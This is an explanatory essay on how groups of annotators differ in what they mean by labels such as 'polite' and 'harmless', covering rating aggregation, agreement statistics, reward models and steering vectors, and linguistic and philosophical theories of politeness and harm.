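# How the meaning of labels such as "polite" and "harmless" varies between groups of annotators

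## How a one-word label becomes a target for controlling a model

An attribute label is a word such as "polite", "toxic", "helpful" or "harmless" that people apply to texts so that a computer can learn to recognise or produce such texts. These people are called annotators, or raters, and each text they judge is an item. A website may use their answers to build a classifier, a model that predicts whether the word applies, and hide comments that the classifier marks as toxic. An AI company may train a chatbot to write the kind of replies that raters found more helpful, or adjust a model's internal state while it runs so that it writes more politely.

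Raters come from different countries, speak different dialects and grew up with different manners, so they may not all call the same texts "polite". If they don't, a developer who makes a model "more polite" is moving it towards some people's idea of politeness and possibly away from other people's.

### From a slider to a score

"Polite" is a useful example because one research group documented nearly every step of the process. *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) uses requests that Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote to one another. The researchers hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rater read 13 requests as if a co-worker had emailed them, and rated each one on a slider from "very impolite" to "very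 polite". Five people rated each of nearly 11,000 requests.

To aggregate the five slider positions into one number, the researchers converted each rater's answers to z-scores, subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation, and then averaged the five results. They labeled the top quarter of requests "polite" and the bottom quarter "impolite", and left the middle half out of the classifier's training. Excluding the middle half made sense because the five raters rarely all agreed on those requests. On Wikipedia, all five chose the same side of the slider's midpoint for 51% of requests in the top quarter and 62% in the bottom quarter, but for only 3% and 8% in the two middle quarters.

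Two of these choices limit what the data can reveal about groups. Only US residents could take part, so the data don't show how readers in India or Japan would have rated the requests. Rescaling removes an annotator's habit of picking high numbers, but it would also remove a sincere opinion that most of these requests are rude.

Other projects take a majority vote, or have raters discuss each disagreement until they agree on an answer. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, accept such methods where an item has one right answer, but argue that disagreement in subjective tasks is information worth keeping. In practice, people often hold both views at once. For example, the rater instructions in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) explain that no text has a single correct rating, but also that averages of the ratings will be used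 to train a model.

### Three controls built from the answers

The first two formulas below use the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A classifier gives a text x a score s(x) based on its features and converts that score into a predicted probability that the label applies:

p(polite | x) = σ(k · s(x) + b)

Training sets the constants k and b and the weight of each feature in s so that the probabilities fit the labels. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used single words and markers such as thanks, apologies and hedges as features. Their classifier matched the label on 83.8% of Wikipedia requests, compared with 86.7% for a new set of human raters, and they then used it to score about 400,000 requests. Anyone can turn this measurement into a control by picking a cutoff for p and blocking or rewriting whatever falls below it.

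A reward model learns from choices instead of single ratings. A rater sees two replies, a and b, and picks the better one. The model gives each reply a number r, and a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts the gap between the numbers into the probability of the choice:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives 0.73. Once r fits the recorded choices, developers use it to train another model by rewarding high-scoring replies. The AI company Anthropic did this in 2022 for "helpful" and "harmless", and largely let raters decide what the two words meant. The choices behind such models are noisy. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new raters repeated the choices from an existing preference dataset and matched the original pick 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected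 by chance.

A steering vector works inside the model. As a language model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, at each layer. A developer gathers texts that show the attribute (the set D₊) and texts that don't (D₋), records the activations h(x) for each, and subtracts one average from the other. In the notation of *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), slightly simplified:

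v = (mean of h(x) over D₊) − (mean of h(x) over D₋)

The developer then adds β · v to the activations while the model writes, and a larger β steers the model more strongly. Early versions of this method subtracted one prompt's activations from another's, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the later version, which averages over many pairs of prompts. A person, or now often a language model, uses the label to sort texts into the two sets. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes contrasting an attribute with its opposite from contrasting it with its absence. For politeness, D₋ could contain rude texts or merely neutral ones, and the two choices can produce different vectors.

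### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check labels with an agreement statistic, often Krippendorff's alpha in this literature. It equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a small example with two raters and ten items. Suppose the items are requests and the raters, Meg and Owen, label each one "polite" or "not polite". The table shows how many requests received each combination of labels.

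| | Owen: polite | Owen: not polite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meg: polite | 1 request | 1 request |
| Meg: not polite | 3 requests | 5 requests |

Meg and Owen match on six items out of ten, which sounds passable. Alpha compares the disagreement they actually had, Dₒ, with the disagreement that chance would produce, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The two annotators differ on four of ten items, so Dₒ = 0.4. Dₑ is the share of mismatched pairs expected if all 20 answers (6 "polite" and 14 "not polite") were shuffled and paired at random, which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. So α = 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095, barely better than chance. Two people who nearly always answer "not polite" will often agree even if they don't read the items.

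Social scientists commonly require an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Alpha is often far lower for subjective labels, and was 0.25 for the repeated preference choices in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. It also tends to be lower when a label is rare. In four of the studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and alpha stayed below 0.45 even though raters gave the same answer more than 85% of the time.

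The bigger limitation is that alpha measures how much raters disagree but not why. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) show that quite different patterns of individual emotion labels can produce identical vote shares, so a researcher who keeps only the vote shares can't recover the pattern that produced them.

### Why two groups can rate one text differently

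Two groups may rate the politeness of the same request differently because they count different things towards the word, which is a weighting difference. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found a pattern like this in the offensiveness ratings that 262 people gave to 1,500 Reddit comments, using a multilevel model, a regression that gives every rater and every item its own offset before it estimates group effects. No trait of the raters mattered by itself, but hateful words raised the ratings of older raters more than those of younger ones. The offsets had already accounted for each person's general strictness, so the remaining difference was in how much hateful words counted towards the rating.

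Groups may instead count the same things but need different amounts of them before the word applies, which is a threshold difference. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) expresses this as an equation. The log-odds that a rater picks the next higher category equal the comment's hatefulness, minus the difficulty of the question, minus the rater's severity, minus a term for that step on the scale. Under this model, a severe rater and a lenient one should answer differently about the same comment, and each needs only to be consistent. Because severity is one number per person, the equation cannot represent a rater who cares more than others about slurs and less about threats. Gaps in severity can be large. In one round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new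 rater marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two experienced raters marked 30.0% and 24.7%.

A reading difference comes earlier, when the groups interpret the text itself differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which raters who learned the likely dialect of a tweet became significantly less likely to call it offensive. The natural explanation is that they now understood the phrasing as ordinary in African American English, but the ratings alone can't rule out that they applied a more lenient threshold to those speakers.

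Groups can also hold the same opinion but give different ratings. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), Japanese participants gave higher average ratings than Argentine and Italian participants (2.69 against 1.98 and 1.97) and used the ends of the scale about half as often. After the researchers converted each person's ratings to z-scores, the overall gap between countries practically disappeared. The countries still differed in which tastes they associated with which music, so scale use explained only the difference in average ratings.

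It is hard to separate scale use from thresholds using ratings alone. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, separate them in theory, with one function for how severe an item seems to a rater and another for the score the rater then gives, but only the score is observable.

Much of the variation in labels does not follow group lines. In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a study of four language tasks in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time, and they warn against inferring an individual's judgments from group membership. Individual raters also have stable habits. Öhman and colleagues compared 76 raters with others who had judged the same texts. Most chose about as many emotion labels as the others did, but one chose nearly two more per text. Raters also differed in which similar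 emotions, such as anger and annoyance, they tended to select together, even after accounting for how many labels they used overall.

### Groups A, B and C

The example below, with invented groups and numbers, illustrates the difference between weights and thresholds. Each text has or lacks each of two independent features, deference and friendliness, so (1, 0) is a deferential text that isn't friendly. Real raters respond to both kinds of cue. In the data of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, requests with markers of deference averaged 0.78 on a scale where the typical request scored 0, and requests with greetings averaged 0.43.

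Group A gives both features a weight of 0.707 and calls a text polite when the total passes 0.5. Group B counts only deference, with a weight of 1 and the same threshold. Group C uses the same weights as Group A but a threshold of 1.0.

| Text (deference, friendliness) | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.707, polite | 1, polite | 0.707, not polite |
| (0, 1) | 0.707, polite | 0, not polite | 0.707, not polite |
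| (1, 1) | 1.414, polite | 1, polite | 1.414, polite |
| (0, 0) | 0, not polite | 0, not polite | 0, not polite |

B and C both disagree with A. B gives no weight to friendliness, while C looks for the same qualities as A but requires more of them. The alpha values are in a sense backwards, because over the four texts alpha is higher for A and B (0.53), who have different ideas of politeness, than for A and C (0.13), who share one.

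Counting how often each group answers "polite" doesn't help either. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) splits disagreement into the part that unequal yes-rates make unavoidable and a remainder. The remainder is zero for A and C, as one would hope, but it is also zero for A and B, because every text that B calls polite, A calls polite too. According to the same paper, groups whose decisions are nested in this way may still rank the texts differently.

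When one rater from each group votes, the majority label is "polite" for (1, 0) and (1, 1) and "not polite" for the other two texts. These labels are identical to B's, so the aggregated label does not depend on friendliness, even though two of the three raters value friendliness as much as deference.

The kind of disagreement also determines which controls it affects. A classifier trained on C's labels would reject texts that A considers polite. A reward model would not capture this difference, because thresholds don't affect pairwise choices. If r is each group's total, A and C have identical preferences and choose (1, 0) over (0, 1) with probability 0.5, while B does so with probability 0.73. If the two features are treated as the activations and the four texts are equally common, A's labels and C's labels both give a steering vector of (0.67, 0.67), while B's give (1, 0), which pushes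 towards deference alone. A's and C's vectors would also differ from each other if deferential texts outnumbered friendly ones in the sample.

### What a stable meaning would require

Survey researchers face the same problem when they compare attitudes across countries, and they test for it in stages. Metric invariance requires equal loadings in every group, where a loading is how strongly an answer depends on the underlying attitude. Loadings correspond roughly to the weights here, and *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* treats their equality as the sign that a construct has essentially the same meaning in each group. Scalar invariance adds the requirement of equal intercepts, which *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* also calls item thresholds. Groups A and C would pass the metric test but fail the scalar one,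 while A and B would fail the metric test.

Unequal thresholds are a smaller problem if someone can measure them. In *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life*, respondents read three short descriptions of a fictional person, Jo, and rated Jo's health in each, then rated their own health on the same scale. Since everyone read the same descriptions, the ratings of Jo showed where each respondent set their thresholds. The same method could work for politeness if raters judged a fixed set of requests and all understood those requests alike. So "polite" has a stable meaning across groups when they give the same weights to the same features and their thresholds are either equal or known well enough to correct for.

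## Theories of what words like "polite" and "harmless" mean

Linguists disagree about whether politeness is the same thing everywhere, and philosophers have a similar disagreement about harm. Few of them were writing about annotators, but most of their theories have implications for ratings. Some imply that groups judge by the same features and differ only in their thresholds, others that groups weight features differently, and a few that raters have no fixed answer to give.

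### Politeness as care for face

Most later work on politeness either uses or attacks the theory in Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). They studied Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, and found that speakers of these unrelated languages phrase polite remarks in very similar ways. They explained this with "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to protect. Positive face is the desire for approval, and negative face is the desire to act without interference. Criticising someone's cooking threatens their positive face, while asking them for a loan threatens their negative face because it pressures them to lend.

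Speakers soften these threats. They can stress closeness, with nicknames and jokes, or show reluctance to impose, with hedges and apologies. How much softening an act needs depends on its weight:

W = P + D + R

P is the listener's power over the speaker, D is the social distance between them, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. Levinson (2025), in *The Interaction Engine and Social Life*, illustrates this with borrowing money. "Hey, lend me $5, Julie" is enough with a roommate, but borrowing $50 calls for something like "Would you by any chance have $50 I could borrow". The speaker might use the longer version even for $5 with a colleague they hardly know, since a larger D has the same effect as a larger R.

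The formula predicts what speakers say. To apply it to raters, suppose they call a request polite when its softening, s, is at least W. If one culture treats every request as two points weightier than another does, its raters will need two more points of softening to call any given request polite. The two cultures will differ only in their thresholds and will still rank the requests in the same order.

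But R can also vary from act to act. Suppose one culture gives asking for money an R of 3 and asking someone's age an R of 1, and another culture reverses these values. If close equals (P and D are 0) make each request with a softening of 2, raters in the first culture will find the question about age polite and the request for money rude, and raters in the second will find the opposite. Both groups are following the same rule, but to a researcher who looked only at the ratings, they would seem to care about different things. So face theory predicts that groups give softening the same weight, but that their thresholds may depend on what the speaker is asking for.

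Pizziconi defends a universal theory of roughly this kind in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*. On this view, all cultures use the same devices to attend to face, but they differ in what counts as losing or gaining it and in how openly people must attend to it. Pizziconi also faults Brown and Levinson for neglecting R, the part of the formula that would account for most of the cultural variation.

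Levinson also draws on films of friendly teasing among English speakers, Rossel Islanders in Papua New Guinea and members of a Mayan community in Mexico. In all three groups, the people being teased turned away or covered their faces. This is decent evidence that embarrassment works similarly across cultures, but much weaker evidence that the three groups would call the same sentences polite. Levinson accepts that the theory's predictions fail in some cultures.

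### Politeness as knowing one's place

The best-known objection came from linguists who work on Japanese. In 1988 Yoshiko Matsumoto discussed the sentence "Today is Saturday", which a Japanese speaker can end with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, depending on who is listening. The speaker has to choose an ending even though naming the day doesn't impose on anyone, and a bad choice can offend. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, quotes Matsumoto's explanation that what matters most to a Japanese person is "the position in relation to others in the group", not personal territory.

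Sachiko Ide used the term *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment", for the side of politeness that consists of using the forms that rank, role and setting require. Ide contrasted it with "volition", which covers the jokes, hedges and other strategies that Brown and Levinson describe. Ide's *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness* traces discernment partly to the many Japanese expressions that mark a speaker's attitude to the context, and partly to a sense of self that distinguishes ingroup from outgroup.

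Ide's group also made a universal claim, although this debate is often described as Western universalism against Japanese particularism. As Pizziconi points out, Hill, Ide and colleagues wrote in 1986 that discernment is the basis of politeness for all speakers. In their account, discernment sets the minimum obligations, and volition allows optional changes on top. They thought discernment was more prominent in Japanese and volition in American English.

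Defenders of face theory have tried to explain the Saturday example. Mayumi Usami explained the endings through P, since a more powerful listener makes any act weightier. Haugh replies that this doesn't explain why a remark about Saturday would threaten anyone's face at all, which seems right. Haugh proposes that Japanese politeness depends on the group a person belongs to and where they stand relative to others. A secretary who takes a call from outside the company will use humble forms about his own boss, because to the caller the two belong to one group. Someone who drops the suffix *-san* from a friend's name among friends should use it when talking to the friend's parents. A rater who saw only the sentence could not tell whether the speaker had chosen the right form.

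Newer work on Japanese honorifics counts against the strict version of discernment, in which rank and setting dictate the form. *Introduction* (Pizziconi, 2013), an overview of that work, describes speakers who switch between formal and informal styles within one conversation to present themselves in different ways. The weaker claim that people share a sense of what is normal in a setting, and that departures from it carry meaning, still holds. Some constraints also seem hard to escape. In a study by Naomi Geyer, speakers who had switched to an informal style to tease returned to honorifics when they addressed a superior. *Rethinking discernment* also warns against sorting cultures into East Asian "discernment" and Western "volition", a division that captures little beyond stereotypes.

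Even the weak version predicts that raters will weight discernment and volition differently. Raters for whom discernment matters most should mark a text down when its form doesn't suit the listener's rank, even if the text is a plain statement of fact. Raters for whom volition matters most should respond more to hedges and apologies. To test this, a researcher would have to vary the relationship between speaker and listener separately from the softening. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues told all their raters to imagine a request from a co-worker, which is a sensible way to reduce noise but means the ratings can show little about discernment. A study in Japan would also need a translation of "polite", and the usual one, *teineina*, may not have the same meaning.

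### What people mean by "polite"

Both camps treat politeness as a technical concept. Richard Watts and Gino Eelen distinguished first-order politeness, which is what ordinary people mean when they call someone polite, from second-order politeness, which is whatever a theorist defines it to be. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi finds that scholars equate politeness with formality, deference, indirectness, etiquette and tact, among other things, and attributes some of their conflicting findings to a failure to separate the technical concept from the everyday one.

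Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that Brown and Levinson produced a good theory of softening but mislabelled it as a theory of politeness. Most softened speech is merely appropriate, and nobody notices it. "Could you lend me your pen?" strikes most people as normal, and between a husband and wife "Lend me your pen" may be just as normal. "Oi! Pen!" can be friendly banter. A request that opens with "I wonder whether you would be so very kind" is likely to sound ironic or excessive. Locher and Watts therefore use a continuum from impolite through merely appropriate and polite to over-polite, and they expect people to react similarly to its two ends.

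A slider from "very impolite" to "very polite" gives raters no way to mark a request as over-polite. One rater might give a heavily hedged request the top score because of its hedges, while another might find it grovelling and score it low. For at least some raters, adding hedges would then raise the score up to a point and lower it after that, and a single weight on hedging could not describe this pattern.

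Locher and Watts conclude that no expression is polite in itself, and that reactions to it may vary even in the same context. They also distrust rating tasks, because how someone rates an example on a polite–impolite scale may differ from what they would have felt in the conversation. Watts (2003) goes further and treats the meaning of "polite" as something people dispute as they use the word, which would mean that there is no fixed correct rating.

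However, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a classifier on thanks, hedges and similar cues, and it matched the labels of most clear-cut Wikipedia requests, so their US raters must have responded to wording fairly predictably. Locher and Watts could answer that the task created this regularity by requiring a judgment that people seldom make while reading. In that case, a model trained on the ratings learns what people call polite when asked, which may not be what they like in a conversation.

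### What counts as harm

Definitions of harm come mostly from moral and legal philosophy. On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The size of the harm is how much better their life would have gone without the event.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg defined harm for the purpose of deciding what the law should prohibit. Harm in this sense is a setback to a person's interests, such as their health or financial security, that also wrongs them. Feinberg used a counterfactual test to decide whether an interest had been set back, so his main addition to counterfactual accounts is the requirement that the person be wronged. Adults who freely take a risk that turns out badly have usually not been wronged, because they consented to it. Feinberg treated offence separately in *Offense to Others* (1985), where he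 asks readers to imagine 31 revolting, embarrassing or infuriating scenes on a bus. A passenger might hate these scenes without suffering any setback to their interests.

These definitions can classify the same chatbot reply differently. For example, Elena, an experienced climber, asks for the fastest winter route up a mountain, and the chatbot answers, "The north gully is quickest, but it often avalanches in February and you'd have no phone signal." She would have stayed at home without the answer, but she goes alone and an avalanche breaks her leg.

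The reply was harmful on the counterfactual account, because it left Elena worse off than she would otherwise have been. It was harmless on Feinberg's definition, because she asked for the information, got a true answer and knowingly took the risk. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one or two details.

| Case | Worse off than otherwise? | Wrongful setback to her interests? | Offensive? |
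| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reply; she goes and breaks her leg | Yes | No | No |
| Same reply and injury, but she would have found the route in a guidebook and gone anyway | No | No | No |
| False reply that the gully is safe; she goes and breaks her leg | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crude joke about dead climbers and no route; she stays at home | No | No | Yes |

Raters who applied these definitions would disagree because they weight different things. On the counterfactual account, only how things turn out for Elena matters, while on Feinberg's, honesty and consent matter too. A rater who treats offence as a kind of harm would also call the joke harmful. That last disagreement may be one of degree, since on some theories of wellbeing any unpleasant feeling makes a life slightly worse. The joke then does a very small harm, and whether a rater labels it harmful depends on their threshold.

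Both definitions have problems. It seems odd that a guidebook on Elena's shelf could make the chatbot's reply harmless. The counterfactual account can also imply harm where most people see none. In a 2012 example from Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him. By similar reasoning, a chatbot might harm a user by not answering a question when the answer would have helped. Feinberg's definition avoids this result only by relying on a theory of what people owe one another, and cultures may differ about that at least as much as they differ about harm.

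Even people who define "harmless" the same way may rate differently, because annotators see only the reply and not its consequences. They have to guess who is asking, whether that person would find the information elsewhere and how likely an injury is. A rater who lives where avalanches are common may guess differently from one who has never seen snow. Raters whose guesses match may still have different thresholds, with one requiring a higher chance of injury than the other before calling the reply harmful.

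### Describing and judging at once

"Polite" and "harmful" both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams called such concepts thick in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), with examples such as treachery, brutality and courage. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "right", evaluate without describing much.

Philosophers dispute whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term can be separated. R. M. Hare argued that they can. On his view, "polite" would mean something like "observes certain forms", plus approval. Two groups could then label the same texts polite even if one admires those texts and the other finds them stuffy. Their disagreement would appear only when someone asked which texts they preferred. A clear written definition of the descriptive part should also get new raters to apply the label the same way.

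John McDowell argued in 1981 that to apply a word like "courageous" to new cases, a person has to understand why its users care about courage, because the things they call courageous may have nothing else in common. If he is right, groups with different values would sort texts differently. A list of neutral features might fit the texts that raters had already labelled but would fail on new ones.

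Locher and Watts supply some evidence for Hare's side. They expect many English speakers to dislike the "so very kind" request and still classify it as "polite", so people can at least sometimes call a request polite without approving of it. McDowell's defenders can reply that those speakers recognise excessive politeness because they know what politeness is normally for. The classifier results don't settle the matter either, because a classifier that succeeds on more requests of the same kind could still fail on a new kind. A more informative test would be whether people who reject a group's values could learn to predict its labels for unfamiliar texts.

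W. B. Gallie's 1956 paper "Essentially Contested Concepts" describes evaluative words, such as "art" and "democracy", that people keep arguing about for good reasons. The people who use such a word admire the same original example, which has several valuable parts, but they rank the parts differently. Each side defends its ranking, knowing that others reject it.

The invented Groups A and B from the discussion of weights fit the first part of Gallie's account. Both call a deferential and friendly text polite, but they disagree about a text that is only friendly. Gallie would predict agreement on the model case and stable, reasoned disagreement elsewhere. Adding raters would not resolve the disagreement. If a project made its raters talk until they agreed, Gallie would suspect that someone had just given in.

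It is less clear that "polite" is contested in Gallie's full sense, which requires people to know they are in a contest. Locher and Watts say that the "discursive dispute" over politeness needn't involve actual disagreement about the word. "Harmful" is a better candidate, since online platforms and their users argue openly about what it should cover.

### When both raters seem to be right

Suppose Meg and Owen both read an email carefully, and Meg says it is polite but Owen says it isn't. If there is a single correct standard of politeness, at least one of them is wrong, and a researcher can reasonably treat their disagreement as error.

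Contextualists think that "polite" works more like "tall". A man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, and in the same way Meg may mean "polite by the standards of my office" while Owen means "polite by the standards of his". In that case both are right, and they aren't contradicting each other. But people in their position usually feel that they disagree. Relativists such as John MacFarlane try to account for that feeling. They hold that Meg and Owen are considering the same claim, but that its truth depends on the standards of the person assessing it.

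Contextualists and relativists disagree about earlier remarks when the speaker's standards change. If Meg calls an email polite but finds it curt after moving abroad, a contextualist would say that her original remark is still true, because it was about the standards she had then. A relativist would instead expect her to take it back.

Ratings alone can't show whether contextualists or relativists are right, because on both views a "standard" could be a threshold or a set of weights. But which view is right affects whether it makes sense to combine the ratings. If contextualists are right, averaging Meg's and Owen's answers is like averaging today's temperatures in Cairo and Oslo, where both readings may be accurate but the average describes neither city. Relativists can say that the raters answered the same question, though there is no neutral standpoint for judging their answers. On either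 view, people who know Tokyo offices should disagree less when asked "Would this be polite in a Tokyo office?" If they don't, differing standards are a poor explanation of the original disagreement.

### Words that wait for a meaning

The political theorist Ernesto Laclau used the term "empty signifier" for a word with no fixed meaning, which competing groups can all support while each gives it a different meaning. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to "alignment", the goal of making AI systems behave as people want. Hardly anyone objects to alignment in principle, but researchers have taken it to mean fitting a model to people's preferences, intentions, goals or values, among other things, and these can conflict.

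Anyone building a dataset of ratings has to decide which qualities raters will judge and how to define those qualities. Kirk and colleagues treat these as separate decisions. Researchers can ask raters a broad question, such as which of two replies is better, or a specific one, such as which is less harmful. They can then prescribe a definition or let raters use their own.

Many projects choose a word and leave it undefined. In one Anthropic study of attempts to provoke bad behaviour from chatbots, the researchers wrote, "We do not define what 'harmful' means", and left the decision to the people making the attempts. Another dataset uses Reddit votes as a measure of "helpfulness", though nobody told the voters to consider it. One research team asked raters how much an edit had improved a reply's "alignment with human values". If a word has no specific content, raters have no common features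 to weigh, so their answers should depend heavily on who they are and what the instructions suggest.

Kirk and colleagues think some meanings are widely shared. They quote a 1745 Polish dictionary's definition of a horse, which is that everyone can see what one is, and they expect little argument over a quality such as length. Even with harm, they expect people to agree about the extremes, for instance that a chatbot shouldn't try to endanger life, and to disagree at the margins. A universalist could accept this, since people who shared one meaning but set different thresholds would show the same pattern.

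Raters who scored the politeness of Wikipedia requests were also unanimous far more often about requests in the top and bottom quarters than about those in the middle. But this pattern partly follows from how the requests were sorted, because a request reaches the top quarter only if its five raters gave it high scores on average. A fairer test would have one set of raters choose the extreme requests and a second set, from another country, rate them.

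## Surveys, corpora and experiments on the word "polite"

The most direct way to find out whether two groups mean the same thing by "polite" is to ask them. Linguists have done this with questionnaires, and have also searched large collections of text to see how people use the word unprompted. Both methods can show which qualities people associate with politeness, and so which features might lead them to label something "polite".

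### "Polite" and *teineina*

Ide, Hill and colleagues (1992), in *The concept of politeness*, asked Americans and Japanese to judge a set of behaviours against several adjectives, including "polite" or its usual Japanese translation, *teineina*. They concluded that the two groups share a basic notion of politeness, but that only the American word overlaps with "friendly", meaning that people who call a behaviour polite also tend to call it friendly.

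In *Cross-cultural Analysis of the Concept of Politeness*, Kato followed this up with ten American and ten Japanese adults in Tucson, Arizona, nearly all of them graduate students. Kato first asked them how they would explain "be polite to others" to a child. Both groups most often mentioned wording, such as saying "please" and "thank you", followed by considering other people's feelings.

The participants then judged nine things a student might do with a professor, on a scale from 1 (almost always polite) to 4 (not polite). Three were acts of deference: apologising, speaking formally, and stressing that they would soon return a borrowed book. Six were acts of closeness, such as telling jokes, praising the professor's clothes or using the professor's first name. The acts of deference averaged 1.5 or lower in both groups, and the groups' averages never differed by more than 0.4. The Americans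 rated five of the six acts of closeness more polite than the Japanese did, by more than 0.5 in each case.

In Kato's study, both the Americans and the Japanese considered deference more polite than closeness. Kato had expected the Americans to rate closeness higher, because Brown and Levinson had described the western United States as a culture of closeness and Japan as one of deference.

This looks like a weighting difference, in which both groups value deference but the Americans give more credit for closeness. The averages could also come from a threshold difference, in which one group is stricter about what counts as polite. Strictness would show clearly in the ratings of jokes and compliments, but the deferential acts scored so near the polite end of the scale that a stricter group had little room to mark them down.

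Kato's last task is better evidence for a weighting difference, because a difference in strictness alone need not change how people rank things. Participants ranked seven adjectives by how close they were in meaning to "polite" or *teineina*, with ties allowed. Eight of the ten Americans ranked "considerate", "well-mannered" and "respectful" first or second. All ten Japanese participants ranked "well-mannered" first or second, and seven ranked "respectful" that high, but only four did so for "considerate". Four Americans and no Japanese participants ranked "friendly" second or third.

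However, the study is tiny. The difference over "friendly" depends on four people, and if nationality had no effect on the answers, all four would end up in the same group about 9% of the time. Kato ran no statistical tests and calls the findings preliminary. The Japanese participants were also living in Arizona, which may have made them answer more like Americans or become more aware of the contrast. Because every act involved a professor, some of them may have objected to joking with a superior, not to joking in general.

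### Choosing a translation

The gap between the two groups in these studies may also partly reflect the choice of translation. For "friendly", the Japanese questionnaires used *shitashigena*, which can also mean "familiar" or "intimate". An American asked whether "intimate" is close to "polite" might well say no.

The results for "considerate" show that the form of the question can matter. Few of Kato's Japanese participants thought the word was close to *teineina*. But in *Conceptualizing politeness in Japanese and Greek*, Fukushima and Sifianou (2017) asked 100 Japanese and 100 Greek women students what politeness is, and both groups described it mainly as consideration for others and appropriate behaviour. More of the Greek students mentioned respect, more of the Japanese students mentioned empathy, and only Japanese students mentioned honorifics. These findings needn't conflict with Kato's,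 because people can think that a polite person is considerate without thinking that *teineina* means "considerate".

Linguists have mostly written their theories of politeness in English. *The role of English as a scientific metalanguage for research in pragmatics* (Haugh, 2016) discusses how this may affect research on Japanese, since the language of a description can influence how researchers understand what they describe. Japanese speakers might not start from the English category. Haugh cites Patricia Wetzel's survey of Japanese etiquette books, in which she found that most of their essential vocabulary concerned a person's place, with words for insiders, seniors and subordinates. Pizziconi points out that the general Japanese term for this field, *taiguu hyoogen* ("expressions of treatment"), covers rude as well as polite language.

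In other languages, a translator has several candidates for "polite". The thesis *Metapragmatics of (Im)politeness in Turkish* collects Turkish speakers' accounts of polite encounters using seven different words, including *kibar*, *nazik*, *düşünceli* ("thoughtful") and *saygılı* ("respectful"). English has near-synonyms too, so the number of words doesn't prove that Turkish speakers make finer distinctions about politeness. But a translator of rater instructions has to pick a word, and raters looking for *saygılı* replies might give high ratings to different texts from raters looking for *düşünceli* ones, even if they all had the same opinions about manners.

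Bilingual raters could help separate the effect of the word from the effect of the group. If the same people label the same replies differently under "polite" and *teineina*, the words differ in meaning. If their labels match, but Americans and Japanese who each know only one of the languages still disagree, the cause is more likely to be a difference between the groups.

### "Polite" in Britain and America

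Comparing two English-speaking countries avoids the translation problem. In *Notions of politeness in Britain and North America*, Culpeper, O'Driscoll and Hardaker (2019) searched the Oxford English Corpus, a large collection of English texts, for words that tend to occur with "polite", and clustered them. They checked the results against tweets from known locations.

Culpeper and colleagues found that friendliness is an important part of politeness in both Britain and the United States, though they also found some support for the stereotypes that British politeness is reserved and American politeness is friendly. According to *what 'polite' means*, a linguist's blog post summarizing the chapter, "polite" occurred 8.8 times per million words in the British texts and 6.8 times in the American ones, and it appeared with cheerful and friendly words at similar rates in both. The clearest difference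 was that British writers also used it alongside "sensible", "reasonable", "straightforward" and "fair", a cluster that did not appear in the American data.

"Respectful" was associated with "polite" in both countries, but also with words such as "compassionate" and "humane" in the American texts and with "courteous" in the British texts. In the tweets, which came from a single 36-hour period, British users seemed to use "respectful" for irony and humour, and about 17% of American uses of "friendly" had a negative tone, for example implying that someone was untrustworthy. A developer who replaced "polite" with a word like "respectful" to make a label clearer could therefore introduce a new difference between raters.

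Co-occurrence is only a rough guide to meaning. Both "polite and friendly" and "polite but distant" put an adjective next to "polite", but only the first suggests that the adjective is part of politeness. People also use "polite" to describe other people at least as naturally as to describe texts, and they may value different things in a polite neighbour and a polite email.

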